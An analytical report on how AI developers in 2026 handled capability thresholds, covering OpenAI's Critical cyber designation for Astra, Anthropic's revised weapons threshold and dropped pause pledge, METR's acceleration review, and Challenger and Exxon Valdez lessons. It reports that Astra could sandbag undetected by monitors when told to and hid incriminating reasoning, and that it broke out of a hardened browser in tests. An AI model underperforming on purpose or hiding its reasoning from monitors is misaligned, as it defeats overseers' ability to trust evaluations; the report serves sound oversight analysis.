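OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer acting on one of these thresholds before release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution |
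| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

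A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

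The tests detected this ability after OpenAI had trained the model but before outside users had access to it. The evaluations behind the August announcement were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI then took 25 days to confirm that Astra was Critical, and began the release two days after that.

The High designation in February had given about six months' warning, which was much longer. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch in that period, but it doesn't seem to have finished preparing for Critical. Since April 2025, OpenAI had said in its framework that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published 11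 days after the first Astra announcement, still described the update as planned. The company also reported that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly the promise is read. The company announced stricter controls as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical, and stopped the work that did not meet them. But it continued smaller-scale work on Astra while still setting the requirements for larger runs. A strict reading could have required it to stop everything until those requirements were complete.

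The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the break-in, in which Astra had no part. The August finding did lead to specific changes, including OpenAI's monitoring of every internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

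At release, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring, which should lower the real figure, but the release depended on them working.

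Because Astra had crossed the threshold, the case for releasing it depended on these safeguards, which are harder to test when a model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to, and OpenAI found it better at respecting safety restrictions. But if a later model scores below another threshold, evaluators will have less reason to believe the result.

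### How wording kept Mythos 5 below a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training with known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

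Whether those findings are compatible depends on the definition of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed on 26 May, two weeks before it published them.

| | February 2026 wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model must do | Significantly help them | Functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise |
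| Size of the harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The February wording comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the details of the revised wording come from version 3.4. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. According to Anthropic's own version history, the purpose was to track the threat more closely.

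Suppose a team has a 2% chance of making a new weapon by itself, 10% with the model, and 30% with a world-leading specialist. The model makes success five times as likely, which most people would call significant help. But it doesn't replace the specialist, so it could cross the February threshold and stay below the revised one.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which covered only significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic didn't say in its summary that the uplift extended to those weapons. The revision lowered the required damage but raised the required ability, so it didn't simply relax the threshold. It also gave evaluators a more definite test by replacing the vague phrase "significantly help" with a description of the team and a comparison between the model and the best AI available in 2023.

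That fixed date prevents a gradual increase from going unnoticed. If each of five models makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, no single step looks large, but together the five make success 3.7 times as likely. OpenAI similarly compares the biological help its models give with the help available from 2021 tools.

The judgement affected safeguards less than one might expect. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic no longer considered its existing biological safeguards sufficient, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with very risky research. Anthropic began sending many biology and chemistry requests made to Claude Fable 5, also covered in the report, to the older Opus 4.8. Its policy calls for a similar step once a model reaches CB-2, which is to extend the existing protections to more uses. The judgement still affects what other people conclude, since a reader who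 sees only "below CB-2" might think the model offers expert attackers little help.

In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty". An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the newest automated CB-2 test known to MCNAIR dated from 28 May, before either Mythos model. The longer a developer keeps the same tests, the more likely newer models are to pass them all, and the more the developer must rely on expert judgement to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

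### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A threshold also constrains a developer less if the developer can change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's original policy, quoted in part in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that the company would pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Karnofsky, whose primer helped explain if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

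Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, and uncertain results made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards also appeared impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

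Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from five points to four. But if the pause also ends safety research that the others rely on, and the risk from each of them rises by 25%, the total returns to five. In this example, a pause would increase the total risk only if losing one company's research and influence raised the others' risk by more than a quarter. Nobody has measured that effect, and a public pause might also persuade others to slow down. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

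Earlier versions of the policy had an exception for competition. The first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI may also reduce its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

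Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought the pledge was binding, and says that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises.

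Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and would rather have Anthropic admit this than retain a promise it would not honour. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals and report regularly on overall risk, including risk from some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the company still largely assesses itself.

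They also argue that under the old policy, where crossing a threshold could force a developer to stop work, the developer had a strong motive to find that its model was below it. Removing the penalty may make the findings more honest, but it also gives them less influence over what the developer does. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for such models whether or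 not they crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 also removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that the company may have come to think a cyber catastrophe unlikely. Six months later, OpenAI declared a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

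Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It would then have to make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise doesn't apply if several companies are close together, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

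## Measurements of AI's speed-up inside the laboratories

Anthropic would reach its current threshold for automated research if it built a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helped double the pace at which its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both conditions and follows what Anthropic wrote about the second in the filings for its stock market listing.

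Faster progress weakens a developer's other reasons for ruling out dangerous capabilities. If the pace doubled, tests six months apart would have to allow for a year of progress at the old rate, and a company that expected to have 18 months to build a safeguard would have nine. In a summary of its work at Anthropic, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that if AI greatly sped up AI development, extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly. This could happen well before AI can do all the research. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

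### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. According to Zinner, the company compares its pace with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI's help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. The trend must also seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues.

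Anthropic warns in its policy that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because research also takes computing power. If staff account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, doubling the staff's output raises total effort by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Staff would have to become eight times as productive to double total effort. This calculation assumes each input can partly replace the other, as with p = 0 in the economists' function.

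Anthropic reaches the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling. Including expectations lets the company act before it has a year of results, but it also means a forecast can determine whether it has reached the threshold.

### Reading the pace from benchmark scores

Anthropic's main measure is AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. The company plots its record-setting models by date, fits a straight line to the earlier ones, and compares its slope with that of the later ones. The line fitted to the eight models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

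One model above the line could be a single jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not help distinguish the two. It was only about one point above the old line, within the usual error. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not change the calculation.

The slope also takes time to respond to a speed-up. If the pace doubled six months ago, progress over the past year is only 1.5 times the old yearly amount. The delay is longer still because the research behind a model happens before anyone can measure the model's score. In its filings, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

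| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic reported it | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July (last date covered) | August risk report | An acceleration of less than twofold |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5-fold |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7-fold |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | It might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
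| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected |

The two middle figures come from thezvi, and the August and November statements come from Zinner. An estimate can rise simply because the company adds new models to the calculation, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.7 does not show that Anthropic sped up during the autumn.

In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 came from causes other than AI, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining that pace. The threshold still seemed to be ahead for two separate reasons: the measured acceleration was less than twofold, and AI had not caused all of it.

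### Self-reports and lines of code

Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them far more than the benchmark trend suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

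In METR's own 2025 trial, software developers felt that AI had made them faster, but they were 19% slower with it. This is a good reason for caution about self-reported speed-ups, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether they have gained or lost time. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it can't show how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers now.

METR had difficulty repeating the trial. It began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour (METR, 2026). As more people came to rely on AI, the sample became less representative. METR warned that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. For example, if AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60% and does nothing for the rest, the developer works about 1.4 times as fast overall. But if the developer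 enters only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, because the others are too tedious to do without it, the measured speed-up is zero.

The 2025 trial may therefore make the 12-fold figure seem less believable than it should, while the follow-up suggests that controlled studies can now miss large gains. Neither study provides a factor for converting Slack poll responses into a measured speed-up.

METR also surveyed technical workers more widely, asking how AI had changed the value of their work. On average, they put the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR (2026) found the answers broadly consistent, and only 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to remove, but the estimates could still be too high overall. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, and a first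 look at people's published work suggested that the highest estimates were overstated.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had met similar doubts. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a post about a system card in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain and a mean gain above threefold. The post's author suspected that the numbers were inflated, but noted that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of another staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies these objections to the report's argument about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Mythos Preview. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not find the conclusion false.

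Counting output avoids relying on people's own estimates of their speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output, which rises by less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. In every model he used, coding agents more than doubled total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before and that code was equally concise. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

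The result depends heavily on that proviso. In a simple model, research output equals code output raised to the power of coding's share of the work, with everything else unchanged. Eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research if coding is half the work, and twice the research if it is a third. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is fourfold, and the research multiples fall to 2.0 and 1.6 respectively.

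Such gains could raise the company's overall pace by much less. With labour at a third of research effort, as before, a true 12-fold gain in productivity would raise total effort about 2.3-fold, and a fourfold gain would raise it about 1.6-fold. The threshold lies between these two figures, so using the polls to decide whether Anthropic had crossed it would require knowing whether staff were overestimating their productivity gains by a factor of three.

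### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, with a review of the research section of Anthropic's August report. METR had not expected a large acceleration. It reasoned that improvements get harder to find and that progress depends on growing computing power, so a large speed-up would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

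The investigators interviewed about 15 key members of staff and worked closely with the two whom METR believed knew most about measuring the speed-up. thezvi reproduces METR's list of the data it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the cost of running agents on them
- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- staff numbers, and which advances the company credited to whom
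- training compute and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys, code counts and documents on research that AI had done by itself

In a few cases, Anthropic held back information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader or vaguer work.

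METR estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae stresses how uncertain that number is. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of that year. Staff told METR that AI was still helping people do research more than doing it independently, although there were signs that independent work would soon become more important.

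The investigators also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. The public can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

This finding weakens but does not refute the argument that a shortage of computing power will stop the feedback loop. If the ceiling is four times the original speed, as in one of the economists' examples, METR might not have seen it at twice the original speed.

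### How the estimate could be wrong

AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research direction. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But it also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

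The comparison period is another source of error. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Epoch's public index provides some evidence against a slow comparison period. Progress on the index sped up from about April 2024, so METR's main comparison period, which began in March 2024, was a fast one for AI as a whole. But Anthropic could still have been slow to benefit from the changes that sped up everyone else.

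METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. But some growth rates had risen further just before METR finished its work, and an average over the year to October would understate the current pace if most of the acceleration came near the end. METR also warned, according to uncutnews.ch, that automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

The result applies only to Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. It attributes these differences to the quality of each company's internal models and how well its staff use them. If that is right, Anthropic's twofold figure is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

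### Models outsiders had not seen

Much of the evidence for acceleration came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The company finished training three of them in 2026, code-named Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August or September) and Model 4 (September or October). METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models.

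Thezvi thinks a reasonable person who saw only the public models could have seen one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He was sceptical of that reading but considered it a valid claim until the internal scores ruled it out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also concluded that the acceleration is visible only if you count unreleased models.

Public indexes showed little sign of a doubling, and the best score on Epoch's index stayed close to its earlier trend. The index combines the work of every developer, so one company could speed up a great deal and catch up with the leader while barely raising the best score. Faster progress at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a steady public trend, even without hidden models.

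Epoch AI, an outside research group, compared seven kinds of curve when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. These included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an exponential. Forecasts depend on the choice of curve, because progress may stay at the new rate if reasoning models started a steeper line, but will keep speeding up if the curve is exponential.

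Other public measures can appear to accelerate when nothing has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company grows steadily at 3.5-fold a year and the other at tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold when the faster one has a fifth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half.

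Model 2's score shows how much progress outsiders could miss. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report disclosed this result but covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4.

### Evidence that Anthropic removed

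METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

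Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

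His argument is plausible for a training method that competitors could copy, but weaker for information that would reveal only how fast Anthropic expects to progress. Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. A forecast might reveal plans to a competitor, but the public also needs it to judge a threshold that Anthropic can count as met based on what it expects.

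Outsiders could check the evidence without making it public. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A second group of reviewers could also examine the same data under the same restrictions, which would show whether the conclusion depends on METR's judgement. A second review is more important because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. thezvi reads METR's report as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but readers can't tell whether another evaluator would agree.

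Anthropic invited METR before its stock market listing. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that this arrangement did not prevent it from contradicting Anthropic.

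### Did the August exclusion fail?

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that it was 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed it was 1.3 or 1.5, which would have left much more time before the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

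METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The exclusion may therefore have been true when Anthropic made it, but the margin was too small to justify setting the possibility aside, because an error of less than 2% in the estimate would have changed the answer.

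METR's October result is similarly inconclusive. If 1.9 is the middle estimate and the uncertainty above it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that AECI growth had at least doubled. That chance is too high to call a doubling unlikely, even though one hasn't been proven. After reading the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

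Whether she is right also depends on which pace is used for comparison, so two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. AI then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2.0 ÷ 1.2). On a strict reading, the pace must be double what it would have been without AI, which is 2.4 times the old rate. On a looser reading, double the old rate is enough because AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

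Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. That now looks too low, because the whole range lies below METR's statistical interval and its top only reaches the bottom of the wider range METR considered believable. Even the 1.7-fold effect of AI alone, calculated above, is well above his forecast. Anyone who used the forecast to rule out a doubling in 2026 would probably have been wrong, although METR's uncertainty is too large to be sure.

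In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Using current measurements to rule out rapid gains is safe only if the company would notice a change in time.

On 9 November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, it wrote that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. The filing does not specify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or a date. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's evidence changed over the autumn or it began to weigh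 the same evidence differently.

### What followed from meeting the threshold

The policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that Anthropic records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' aims. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its established reward programmes combined. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised a fuller report on the pace of progress and on new safety measures.

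On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out more specific steps in an essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

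The 14-day rule acts directly on the feedback loop by delaying when one model can help build the next. If the rule had applied to Models 2, 3 and 4, and each had counted as advancing the frontier, it would have kept Anthropic's newest model out of capabilities research for a total of six weeks between July and the end of October or early November. Researchers could still have used the previous model during those weeks, so the rule would have delayed progress by much less than six weeks.

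Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, and that nobody will be able to confirm the new one. The company had told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably occurred. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

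## How organisations come to treat a scenario as implausible

Anthropic and METR worked from the same figures in August but disagreed about how reassuring those figures were. The people who judge whether a risk is small enough to set aside work inside organisations with schedules, budgets and habits of thought. Accident investigators and sociologists have studied how such judgements went wrong in other industries. In several of the best-known cases, the organisation had seen signs of the danger for years.

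### Damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching in cold weather, but NASA managers went ahead.

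The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates of failure in the main engines varied almost as widely:

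| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that because the space shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

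Past success could not justify management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. If the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. That record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate as under the engineers'. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

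NASA also treated the damage as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something, and the next crack could be deeper. The formula NASA used to predict erosion was uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that uncertainty alone could turn a predicted third of a radius into two thirds.

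NASA changed what counted as a failure in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. American aviation rules treated a cracked blade as a failure, and at first an engine could fly only half as long as two test engines had run successfully. NASA later let blades stay in use up to the earliest running time at which inspectors had found a crack. About two thirds of the blade sets tested beyond that time had cracks. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and Feynman wrote that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

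AI developers have also revised thresholds when their models came close to them, as Anthropic did with those for new weapons and for replacing an entry-level researcher. A revision can be an improvement, and Feynman accepted that the argument about the blades might be right. But the timing gives outsiders more reason to check whether the new wording reflects the danger better or is only easier to satisfy.

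### Mistake or misconduct?

The commission suggested that NASA managers had knowingly taken a risk and broken rules to keep to the launch schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed this and chose the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls finding, 13 months into her research, that three of the most controversial "violations" had followed NASA's rules exactly.

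For example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 and then waived it before every remaining flight until *Challenger*. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place, but members of the commission thought that managers had ignored a ban on flying. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained after their precautions were acceptable.

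Vaughan reconstructed how engineers made decisions about the space shuttle's boosters. After a flight with damaged O-rings, they first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the joint would still hold, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, their decision became a precedent. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the last, and over several years the engineers accepted more and more O-ring erosion. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

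She gives three causes:

- **The production of culture.** Repeated decisions built up a shared belief that the joint was safe.
- **The culture of production.** Engineers and managers alike expected to trade safety against cost and schedule, so doing so did not feel like wrongdoing. One manager said he spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because losing a booster at sea was expensive, whereas the eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.
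- **Structural secrecy.** People knew about the damage, but the organisation's structure hid how serious it was. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because NASA's staff relied on engineering analysis as well as luck. Her strongest evidence is that the engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted the risk, which makes it hard to believe that managers had simply overruled them for years. But Feynman's criticism of the reasoning still holds, since people can sincerely believe an analysis that fits a curve to a process they don't understand.

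Vaughan's account and the commission's lead to different remedies. Replacing the managers could have helped if they had gambled, but if honest people following the rules had made the mistake, their replacements could easily repeat it. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle after foam struck its wing during launch, a kind of damage that earlier shuttles had survived. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's work prescient for this reason.

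### An oil-spill plan for good weather

An organisation can also plan for a disaster while assuming away the conditions that would make it severe. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies responsible for the first response, had a 248-page contingency plan that included a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska had added that scenario because state regulators insisted, and the plan called such a spill "highly unlikely".

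Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, compares the plan with the response:

| | Plan for a 200,000-barrel spill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Floating barriers around the ship | Within 5 hours | At least 35 hours after the grounding |
| Chemicals to break up the oil | On site, probably within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons to hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Weather | Low seas and 5-knot winds | Calm at first, then 70 mph winds on the third day |
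| Coordination | All agencies working together | Officials unwilling to make decisions on their own |

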